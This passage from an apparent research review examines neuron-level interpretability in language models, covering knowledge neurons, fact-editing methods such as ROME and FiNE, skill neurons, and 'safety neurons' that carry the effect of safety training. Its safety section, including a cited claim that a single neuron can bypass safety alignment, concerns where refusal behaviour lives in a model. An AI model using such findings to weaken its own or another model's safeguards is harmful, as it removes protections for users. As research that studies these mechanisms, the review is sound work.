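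The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

The 0.1-percentage-point figure is less damning than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for any second variable to explain. More convincing evidence comes from a broader set of experiments, in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, leaving much more to explain, yet the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task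 they had designed to resemble causal tracing, with the same noise in the input.

Their explanation is that causal tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing measures where a change can alter the output. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, including earlier ones. Their result removes a common argument for storage, that an edit succeeded because it reached the place where the model stored the fact. However, Hase and colleagues did not test BERT or individual knowledge neurons.

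### Neurons for "this" and "these"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested Dai and colleagues' method for finding facts by applying it to English grammar, specifically the agreement between "this", "that", "these" or "those" and the noun that follows. They kept the score, the 20% cutoff and the adjustable share of prompts.

The procedure found one neuron for plural and another for singular. It identified neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and for none paired with "this" or "that". It identified neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most of the singular pairs and none of the plural ones. Grammar and facts fell in the same range on measures of how few neurons a pattern needed and how consistent those neurons were across prompts. The neurons for both grammar and facts were mostly in the upper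 layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those". It also lowered the probability of words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several", which is good evidence that its control extends beyond the original examples. But the probability of "scattered" fell too. "Scattered" usually comes before a plural, but grammar doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron follows how often words occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

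The intervention shifted probabilities consistently but rarely changed which word BERT preferred. In the main test, BERT preferred the grammatical word in 100% of sentence pairs before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards. In three related tests, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited an earlier comparison in which Dai and colleagues' editing method succeeded in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

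Their remaining tests checked whether ROME edits carry over to reversed and synonymous wordings. A person who learns that Canada's capital is now Rome also learns that Rome is the capital of Canada. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued a prompt about Rome with "the capital of Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of such cases, the edits succeeded on the original wording more than 96% of the time but did much worse on reversed or synonymous wordings. Niu and colleagues argued that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", or associations between words, and that these do not amount to knowledge.

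The reversal test supports a narrower conclusion than that. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, in which case a perfect edit to the first would leave the second unchanged. The synonym failures are harder to explain this way, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" lead to the same answer in the same direction. These failures suggest that the edit attached the new answer to particular wording. Measuring neurons can't settle how consistent an association must be to count as knowledge, because that is partly a question of definition.

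### Different phrasings, different neurons

The filter in Dai and colleagues' method assumes that different phrasings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how often this is true. They found the neurons for each phrasing separately and computed a consistency score for the fact:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

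If four phrasings gave the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {5, 6} and {7}, only neuron 1 would recur, and the score would be 1/7, or 0.14. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of nine phrasings.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. They did this with Dai and colleagues' method and two others, in three models.

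| Model | Inconsistent by Dai and colleagues' method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of the consistent facts, Dai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

The percentages depend on the threshold. When a statistical rule set the threshold from the data, the shares for all three methods together were 53%, 70% and 70%. The last column matters more because even the facts that passed had low scores. In LLaMA3-8b, about five in six of the neurons found for a typical "consistent" fact appeared for only one phrasing.

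Alternatively, the neurons may be stable and the methods for finding them noisy. The agreement between three methods is evidence against this, but weaker evidence because all three are versions of integrated gradients and may share the same errors.

In a separate editing test, Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found for one phrasing of a fact and checked whether the change carried over to the other phrasings. In LLaMA3-8b the carry-over score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones, although the edit worked about equally well on the original phrasing for both kinds. Erasing the neurons found for all the phrasings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 105%. That edit changed many more neurons, and without a comparison that erased an equal number of random neurons, it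 is unclear how much of the damage came simply from erasing so many.

They propose that for most facts the neurons are tied to the wording of the question, and that attention selects which ones become active. They call this query localization. Suppressing or strengthening the neurons for a given phrasing considerably changed the probability of the answer to that phrasing. For inconsistent facts, doing the same to the neurons for other phrasings changed it much less. Reducing the highest attention scores for a phrasing made its neurons less active, but had little effect on the neurons for other phrasings or on random neurons.

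They also used this idea to build an editing method that favours neurons whose scores are high on average across phrasings and vary little between them. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing these neurons gave a carry-over score of 0.30 and raised perplexity by 9%. So the original assumption fails for most facts in this model, but choosing neurons this way can recover a useful part of the expected effect.

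### A reanalysis of one layer in GPT-2 Small

The most critical interpretation came from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026), which argued that knowledge neurons help control how much a layer changes a prediction already formed by earlier parts of the model, and don't hold facts at all. The evidence comes from the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. Balogh had already labelled 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as "routing" neurons, based on when they were active and which words they promoted or suppressed.

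Balogh computed integrated-gradients scores for 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these 20 were routing neurons. If the method chose neurons at random, the expected number would be

$$20 \times \frac{27}{3072} \approx 0.18$$

The observed number is about 41 times as high. The paper gives 36.5, which does not follow from its own figures. Eight of the routing neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If each neuron stored one fact, different neurons would have appeared for a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter.

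Balogh acknowledges that the overlap expected by chance is a weak comparison. Integrated gradients select neurons with a large effect on the output, and routing neurons have large effects almost by definition, so some overlap was likely. The repetition of the same neurons across unrelated facts is better evidence.

Zeroing the 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh interprets this to mean that the neurons promote common words such as "the", and that zeroing them gives more weight to the answer supplied by attention.

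The rise is puzzling because, by Dai and colleagues' formula, a neuron has a high score only if zeroing it alone lowers the probability of the right answer. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could have the opposite effect if they interact strongly. The ranking may instead have used the absolute value of the score, so that it included neurons that lower the probability of the right answer, which the 2021 method leaves out. The paper does not say which explanation applies.

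The test supports only limited conclusions because it covers 20 prompts and one layer of one small model, and the paper describes no filter across phrasings. Balogh found no similar routing structure in the other 11 layers and accepts earlier evidence that MLPs in the middle of a model promote correct answers. The paper also leaves open whether its account applies to BERT, and the 2021 figures are evidence against that, since facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. The reanalysis is a good reason to check whether high-scoring neurons recur across unrelated facts, and it makes storage an unlikely explanation for the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

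### Why a successful edit does not prove storage

Neuron-level editing has since become much better. Pan, Wang and colleagues introduced a method called FiNE in *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025). It scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output vector promotes the answer word. For each fact, it selects about 20 top-scoring neurons and learns small changes to their output vectors that together produce the new answer. In GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, 99.8% to 100% of edits succeeded.

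FiNE's edits were also precise. When Pan and colleagues asked about other attributes of the same subject, models edited with FiNE kept their earlier answers in 84% to 93% of cases, compared with 37% to 49% after a ROME edit. In LLaMA-2, FiNE changed about 97,000 weights per fact and ROME about 45 million. In the same tests, Dai and colleagues' original editing method scored between 17% and 21%, slightly below the unedited models. These results support editing a few neurons as a practical technique, but not with the 2021 method.

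Pan and colleagues tested whether FiNE works because it finds the neurons that store the fact. As a control, they replaced the chosen neurons with random ones and left everything else the same.

| Model | Edit succeeds: chosen neurons | Edit succeeds: random neurons | Holds for other names of the subject: chosen | Holds for other names of the subject: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 60.8% |
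| LLaMA-2 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| LLaMA-3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 79.0% |

Editing random neurons made the model give the new answer almost as often as editing the neurons FiNE chose, and just as often in LLaMA-3, so a successful edit does not show that the edited neurons stored the fact. When the question used an alias or synonym for the subject, FiNE's neurons did better than random ones by 11 to 30 points. This gap is the main evidence that FiNE's selection picks out something relevant.

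The arithmetic of an MLP layer explains why random neurons can work. In the 2021 edit, changing the output vectors changes the layer's output by

$$\sum_i h_i\,(8t' - t)$$

where the sum runs over the edited neurons. Whenever these neurons are active, the layer adds a large multiple of the new answer's word vector to the running total, and the model scores a word largely by how well its final state matches that word's vector. The edit needs neurons that are active on the prompt. It does not need neurons that held the old answer, which may still be present elsewhere and simply lose to the new one.

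This also weakens the random-neuron control in the 2021 editing study. A random neuron is often almost inactive at the blank, and a vector multiplied by a number near zero adds almost nothing. Random neurons would therefore have failed whether or not the knowledge neurons stored the facts. A fairer control would have used other neurons that were equally active on the same prompts. Dai and colleagues had such a set in their activation baseline but did not report editing it. FiNE learns its changes by optimisation and can make them larger where activations are small, which probably explains why random neurons do much better with that method.

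For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, the top neurons FiNE identifies in LLaMA-2 promote words such as "India" and "Indian". These neurons would presumably help with any question whose answer is India. The information that Hegde in particular is Indian must lie in whatever activates them for her name, which could be earlier layers or attention.

### Influence and content

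A neuron influences an answer if changing its activation changes the answer, which can be tested by zeroing the neuron. If the neuron also carries the content of a fact, its activation must differ between that fact and others, because a value that is the same for Ireland and France cannot make the model answer "Dublin" for one and "Paris" for the other. This can be tested by copying in the neuron's activation from a different question.

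In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran both tests on the same neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, using ten two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's margin in favour of the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standards, these were capital neurons. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from the other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions (typical size 2.53, typical deviation 0.12), so although the model needed them, they carried no information about which country the question was about.

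The 2021 score cannot detect whether a neuron's activation is constant across facts, because it compares the activation only with zero, not with its value on other facts. The low overlap between relations makes it unlikely that most of BERT's knowledge neurons were constant across relations. It is less clear whether they were constant across facts within a relation. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another question can also give the opposite result. On questions that required two steps of recall, Yavuz found neurons for which this did about as much damage as setting the activation to zero.

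Some neurons fall between a constant signal and a stored fact because they serve a whole relation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes one that is active on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the paper's examples. The neuron strongly affects whether the model names a capital, but it has the same role for many states, so it can't be where the model stores the capital of any one of them.

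The best recent evidence for something like the 2021 claim concerns entities, meaning particular people and places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, including Geva, looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different prompts about it. They examined 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B and found nearly all the top neurons in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level and left recall about Donald Trump at 99.6%. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had this kind of selective effect.

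They also ran the experiment in reverse. They replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity vector at that position, and activated that entity's neuron. The right answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. This is a strong control because the two interventions differ only in which entity's neuron they activated.

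Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which made success more likely, and multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative number does more than remove its contribution. The effects were weaker in the other six models. The neurons also have a different role from the one proposed in 2021. Each one identifies who or what the text is about, and later parts of the model then supply the facts. Yona and colleagues therefore call them access points to knowledge and leave open where the facts are stored.

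## Skill neurons, 2022

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied tasks that depend more on an ability than on a stored fact, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for the neurons behind these abilities in RoBERTa, a model with the same basic design as BERT. On six of seven tasks, one or two neurons predicted the right answer about as accurately as the whole model. The researchers called these skill neurons, and argued that the model needs them to do the task and that they arise in pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text.

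### Prompt tuning

RoBERTa fills in missing words, so a researcher who wants it to classify a review has to turn the label into a missing word. The model receives the review with a blank in front of it, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" at the blank. Prompt tuning improves the answers without changing the model. The researcher inserts extra vectors between the blank and the review, and adjusts them until the right label word becomes likely. These vectors, called soft prompt tokens, take the place of word vectors but need not correspond to any words. Wang and colleagues used 127 of them. For a review $x$, training maximises

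$$P(\text{label word} \mid \text{blank}, p_1, \dots, p_{127}, x)$$

by changing only $p_1$ to $p_{127}$.

Each prompt token passes through all 12 layers as a word would, and attention brings it information from the review. Every MLP neuron has an activation at every prompt token, and that activation varies with the review. Because the prompt tokens are the same for every input, these activations are easier to compare across reviews of different length and wording. When Wang and colleagues instead used the average or maximum activation over the review's words, as earlier studies had, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

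### From activations to a ranking

The method turns each neuron into a classifier with one threshold. For neuron $n$ and prompt token $p$, the threshold is the neuron's average activation at that token over the training texts. The neuron "predicts" a positive label when its activation is above the threshold, and $\text{Acc}(n,p)$ is the share of validation texts on which this prediction is right. A neuron that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, so the score is

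$$\text{Pred}(n,p) = \max\big(\text{Acc}(n,p),\; 1-\text{Acc}(n,p)\big)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.3 at some prompt token, and exceeds 0.3 on 460 of 500 positive reviews and 60 of 500 negative ones. Predicting "positive" whenever the activation exceeds 0.3 is right for 460 + 440 of the 1,000 reviews, so the neuron scores 90%. A neuron for which this rule is right only 15% of the time scores 85%, because the opposite rule would be right for the other 85% of reviews.

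Wang and colleagues trained five separate prompts, took each neuron's score at its best token in each prompt, and averaged the five scores. The top-ranked neurons are the skill neurons. For tasks with three labels, they split the task into two yes-or-no questions, found the top neuron for each question, and trained a small classifier on those two neurons.

The seven tasks covered sentiment (SST-2, IMDB and Tweet), inference between texts (MNLI and QNLI) and topic (AG News and DBpedia). The table gives the accuracy of the whole model after prompt tuning, then the accuracy of the top neurons under three conditions.

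| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Top neurons, tuned prompt | Top neurons, random prompt | Top neurons, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| IMDB | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| Tweet | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| MNLI | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| QNLI | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% |
| AG News | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 62.7% |
| DBpedia | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% |

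Luck in selecting neurons can't explain the high scores. RoBERTa has 36,864 MLP neurons, which makes about 4.7 million pairs of a neuron and a prompt token. If every pair performed at chance, the best one would be right on only about 54% of IMDB's 5,000 validation reviews. Wang and colleagues made the topic tasks easier by keeping only two categories from each, such as business and sports news. Tweet is a clear exception to their claim that skill neurons perform comparably to prompt tuning on every task.

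High accuracy is strong evidence that a neuron detects the label, but not that it controls the model's output. Training the prompt makes the model more likely to compute the label, and neurons in later layers may then merely reflect the result.

### Do the neurons come from pretraining?

Prompt tuning leaves RoBERTa's weights unchanged, so the neurons come from pretraining. Their connection with the task may come from the tuning, however, because the 127 trained prompt vectors could steer information about the label into neurons that normally do something else.

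In the last two columns of the table, the top neuron still reached 78.1% on SST-2 and 96.0% on AG News with random vectors in place of the trained prompt. In a model with random weights, the figures were 52.8% and 62.7%. Pretraining therefore accounts for nearly all of the result for topic and much of it for sentiment, where the trained prompt adds about 14 points. The case for pretraining is weak on MNLI, where random prompts gave 39.8%, only 6.5 points above guessing, and trained prompts gave 74.7%. On Tweet, pretraining made no difference. The model with random weights scored 48.3% in all five runs, as a classifier would if it always chose the most common label.

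Wang and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa to the tasks in two other ways, by training small added layers or by training only the model's bias terms. Disturbing the neurons they had found using prompts made these versions perform worse too. This is better evidence that the neurons matter beyond one trained prompt, although all three methods train the model to give the same labels.

### Disturbing the neurons

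Wang and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its skill neurons by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to neurons' activations. They disturbed more and more neurons, either from the top of the ranking down or in random order. On Tweet, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the top neurons, and the pattern was the same on the other six tasks.

Adding noise makes this comparison fairer than zeroing would. Noise $\varepsilon_i$ on neuron $i$ changes the layer's output by $\varepsilon_i v_i$, whether or not the neuron was active. So perturbing random neurons can't appear harmless just because they were already inactive, which was a weakness of the random control in the 2021 editing study. But the test shows only that the answer is sensitive to these neurons' output vectors, and it could be just as sensitive to noise in a neuron whose activation never changed.

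The result also depends on how one ranks the neurons. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that selective neurons were no more important to a network than other neurons. When Wang and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons by the selectivity index from that study, they also found that disturbing the top neurons did no more damage than disturbing random ones. The top neurons mattered more only when they used their own ranking.

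In a comparison across tasks, the neuron rankings for two sentiment tasks resembled each other more than either resembled the ranking for a topic task, especially in the upper layers. Disturbing one sentiment task's top neurons also hurt the other sentiment tasks more than disturbing the top neurons for topic or inference did. The top neurons for other tasks are a stronger control than random neurons because the same method selected them and they are also highly predictive. The result is evidence that the neurons are selective for a type of task, though not for one dataset. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) also found neurons that mostly affect one task, but it found others that are common to several tasks, and some that help with one task and harm another.

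Wang and colleagues checked whether the neurons merely promote particular label words. They retrained the prompts with random words as labels, and the neuron rankings stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The words most closely associated with the top SST-2 neuron didn't express sentiment.

Wang and colleagues also did the reverse of disturbing the top neurons, keeping the top 2% active in the upper nine layers and freezing the other 98% at their average values. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on SST-2, 4.0 on IMDB and 6.8 on MNLI, and rose by 1.0 on AG News. The small losses suggest that a few neurons suffice, but they did not report results with a random 2% kept active.

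### Replication in RoBERTa and extension to T5

Wang and colleagues studied only RoBERTa. In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the procedure on RoBERTa, extended it to T5, and added paraphrase detection and ethical judgement to the tasks. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and they examined only the encoder.

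Both models had a few highly predictive neurons for each dataset, mostly in the upper layers. The best neurons roughly matched the model's accuracy in RoBERTa, and matched it or fell slightly short in T5. Neuron rankings were again more similar for tasks of the same type than for tasks of different types. Ackermann and Ohmer then set the top 1% to 15% of neurons to zero. They did this instead of adding noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same noise would have affected the two models differently. In both models and on every ordinary dataset, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons.

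They mainly wanted to know what happens on adversarial data, in which small changes such as typos, synonyms or added text mislead a model without changing the correct answer. Accuracy dropped sharply in both models.

| Adversarial version of | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (paraphrase) | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| QNLI (inference) | 45.1% | 60.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 45.3% | 45.4% |

Always choosing the more common answer on the adversarial QQP set would score 59%, so T5's advantage is smaller than it looks. Only its QNLI result is clearly better than such guessing.

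The two models differed more in their skill neurons than in their accuracy. In T5, the ranking of neurons by how predictive they were on ordinary data had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.84 with the ranking on the matching adversarial data, so its skill neurons stayed among the most predictive. In RoBERTa, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.07. T5's figures are somewhat inflated because many of its neurons are nearly always inactive and rank low on any dataset, but the difference remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for T5's generally higher correlations. Zeroing the skill neurons found on ordinary data lowered T5's accuracy on adversarial QQP and QNLI more than zeroing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, it lowered accuracy no more than zeroing random neurons did, and sometimes less.

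RoBERTa's skill neurons thus generalise to related tasks but not to text designed to mislead the model. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust when it keeps using the same skill neurons, but this is only a possibility because the evidence comes from two models. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the creators of the adversarial data developed it by attacking models based on BERT and RoBERTa.

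### How well matched were the random neurons?

Both studies compared skill neurons with an equal number of random ones, so the claim of control has passed the basic version of that test. Neither reports matching the random neurons to the skill neurons in both layer and typical activation. The documentation for Wang and colleagues' code, THU-KEG's *Skill Neuron*, specifies "the same number of random neurons" and mentions no other matching. Ackermann and Ohmer ranked neurons within each layer, which limits differences between layers, but they point out that many of the random neurons in T5 would have been inactive anyway. The evidence for control is therefore weaker in T5 than in RoBERTa, where adding noise and zeroing gave the same result.

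Later work found similar effects in a larger model, using a different method to select neurons. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) reports that deactivating 10% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B, selected as task-specific, did far more harm than deactivating an equal number of random neurons. Training only the selected neurons improved classification by 29.9 points, compared with 1.5 for random neurons.

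All these experiments show that interfering with neurons can damage or improve performance on a task, but none shows that raising a particular skill neuron's activation turns a "negative" answer into a "positive" one, which would be more specific control. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares an author with the 2022 paper, extended the search to text generation and arithmetic but left causal tests to future work. It also shows that "skill" can be too generous a word, because in a small Qwen model the neuron most closely related to success at arithmetic distinguished multiplication questions in which the last digit alone gave away the right option.

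### Neurons further down the ranking

Some neurons will rank highest even when thousands carry similar information. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested how much rank matters by building classifiers from neurons in every part of a ranking. They used gradients, which measure how much a small change in a neuron's activation would change the probability of an answer. A neuron's vote on each question is the option with the largest gradient, or the smallest if that was more accurate in training. The neurons whose votes are most consistently correct rank highest.

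Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga divided a ranked list of Llama 2 7B's 352,256 MLP neurons into 5,504 sets of 64 and used the majority vote within each set as its prediction. On six tasks, including paraphrase and hallucination detection, accuracy declined only gradually from the highest-ranked sets to the lowest, and even the lowest were more accurate than random guessing. They concluded that skill neurons are widely distributed and that other neurons can substitute for them.

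This result is less decisive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a vote can turn many weak signals into a useful one. If 64 neurons were each right 55% of the time on a two-way question and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 79% of the time. Second, a neuron's gradient depends on everything between it and the output, so it can carry information that the neuron's activation lacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any 64 activations would be enough. The closest test with activations is Donnelly and Roegiest's, in which random sets of 100 LSTM units usually beat the sentiment unit. Random subsets also do well in hallucination detection.

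The same study provides further evidence for detection. It applied classifiers based on Wang and colleagues' activation method to four models with three to eight billion parameters. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers on all six tasks. On paraphrase questions, Llama 2 7B answered 52.4% correctly, while the classifier reached 82.5%. The neurons evidently held information that the model was not using to answer.

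Intervention experiments also show that neurons can substitute for one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons that together support a pattern involving "an" and a following vowel. With almost all other MLP neurons in their layers switched off, removing any one of the six, even the one that was strongest by itself, barely changed the model's predictions. The degree of redundancy varied between groups, so this result may not apply to skill neurons. The detection of skill neurons has held up across several models and architectures, but evidence from Llama 2 counts against their uniqueness.

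## Safety neurons, 2024

The skill-neuron experiments worked because each answer came down to a single label word. Safety is harder to measure because a model can refuse a dangerous request in many ways, using many words. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), which shares an author with the skill-neuron paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues developed a method for open-ended answers and reported that about 5% of a model's MLP neurons can restore about 90% of its safety performance. Other researchers have since used the term "safety neurons" for sets they chose in quite different ways, so it is hard to say what anyone has replicated.

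### Copying activations from a safer model

Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each model on ordinary conversations, and then on pairs of answers in which one was less harmful than the other. This second stage, the safety training, turns an unaligned model into an aligned one.

Their first step looks for the neurons that safety training changed most. The unaligned model answers 200 prompts, and both models then process those same answers, so any difference between their activations comes from the training and not from the text. Let $a_i(t)$ and $a'_i(t)$ be the activations of neuron $i$ in the two models at generated token $t$, and let $T$ be the number of generated tokens. The neuron's change score is

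$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(a_i(t) - a'_i(t)\big)^2}$$

The second step tests whether the top-ranked neurons account for the effect of the training. Both models process the prompt. To test what the chosen neurons' activations contribute, the experimenter copies them from the aligned model into the unaligned model, instead of setting them to zero. The unaligned model then generates the next token, which the experimenter adds to the text before repeating the process until the answer is complete.

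A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores. The table shows the average scores when Chen and colleagues copied 20,000 activations. The last column is the improvement from copying divided by the improvement from safety training.

| Model | Before safety training | With activations copied | After safety training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
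| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Gemma passes 90% only if one divides the copied score by the aligned score, which counts safety the model already had as part of the neurons' effect. On three other collections of harmful prompts, the share recovered ranged from 67% to 104%. Copying the activations into the original models, which had gone through neither stage of training, recovered about two-thirds. The effect is therefore large and extends to new prompts, but 90% is near the top of the range.

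### What the controls rule out

Chen and colleagues also copied the activations of 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the safety neurons. This had no effect on safety, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. But the result was almost guaranteed, because copying an activation matters only if it differs between the two models, and most activations barely differed. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1.

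The training method also limited where the effect could be. It gave each MLP neuron one adjustable multiplier and froze the model's other weights, so safety training had to work through MLP activations. Ordinary safety training can change every weight, including those in attention, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this would affect the result. The more informative result is that 20,000 neurons were enough, since the training could have spread its effect evenly over all of them.

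Five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of safety neurons that overlapped by more than 95%. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on a particular seed, but little evidence that it generalizes, because every run started from the same model and used the same data.

### Is 5% of the neurons a location?

Chen and colleagues chose 20,000 neurons in each model, which is 5.7% of the 352,256 neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% of the 458,752 in Mistral and 2.9% of the 688,128 in Gemma. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the 2025 conference version of the study, repeats the figure of about 5%.

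This is an average of 625 neurons in each of Llama 2's 32 layers. Dai and colleagues had assigned about four neurons to a fact, and Wang and colleagues one or two to a skill. Llama 2's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so the experimenter copies nearly five activations per coordinate at every token. The output vectors of 20,000 neurons could, in principle, push the residual stream in any direction. The result is sparse in that the other 94% of neurons can keep their old activations, but the set is still too large for a person to inspect. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) makes a far stronger claim about localisation, that refusal can depend on individual neurons.

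Chen and colleagues also checked which tokens the output vectors of the highest-ranked neurons promote. They found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

As with the sentiment unit, the information the safety neurons carry about the coming answer is also available in many other neurons. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from Llama 2's activations, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be harmful. With 1,500 safety neurons, accuracy averaged 79.4% across four collections of prompts not used in training. With 1,500 random neurons from the same layers, it averaged 78.8% and was slightly higher on three of the four collections. The safety neurons had a clearer advantage with only 150 neurons, at 77.8% against 75.0%.

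### Neurons shared with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues then repeated the procedure with training data that rewarded helpful answers instead of harmless ones. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both the helpfulness and harmlessness sets, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share about 1,100.

They copied these shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness-trained Llama 2 into the safety-trained one. The safety-trained model's helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its safety score worsened by 9.7. Copying in the other direction improved safety by 12.9 and lowered helpfulness by 3.5. They suggest that the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can come with safety training, arises because both goals depend on the same neurons but require different activations.

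This counts heavily against selectivity. The neurons may just be the ones that change when a model learns to converse differently, since both sets of training data consist of open-ended conversations. Rankings from training on reasoning and information extraction resembled the safety ranking much less. Safety and helpfulness then differ mostly in the pattern of activation across the neurons, and much less in which neurons are involved.

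### One name, several definitions

Later papers agree that safety neurons exist, but not on what makes a neuron one of them.

- For Chen and colleagues, it is a neuron whose activation differs most between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart.
- *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a second definition, a neuron that is active on harmful requests and quiet on harmless ones, and attributes it to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*.
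- Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, describe the same work by Zhao and colleagues differently: a neuron whose removal greatly changes the model's internal state on every harmful request in a dataset.
- For Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, it is a neuron that contributes strongly on harmful prompts but not on benign ones.
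- For Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, it is a neuron whose output pushes the residual stream along a refusal direction.

Li and colleagues probably describe Zhao and colleagues' method more reliably, because they followed its published code. Their description also fits the original abstract, which calls the neurons "consistently crucial" for dealing with harmful queries. The unit differs too, since a "neuron" in Zhao and colleagues' method can be a row or column of an attention matrix.

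These definitions can pick out different neurons. A neuron that responds to the word "bomb" equally before and after safety training would be more active on many harmful requests, but its change score would be zero. Another neuron might promote "sorry" only after safety training, which would give it a high change score and perhaps align it with the refusal direction, even if it didn't respond to the request itself. No study appears to have measured how far the sets overlap in a single model, so a successful test of one definition can't yet be counted as a replication of another. *Who Transfers Safety?*, a 2026 conference paper, narrows the term further, to neurons that regulate safety across several languages.

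### Agreement across datasets

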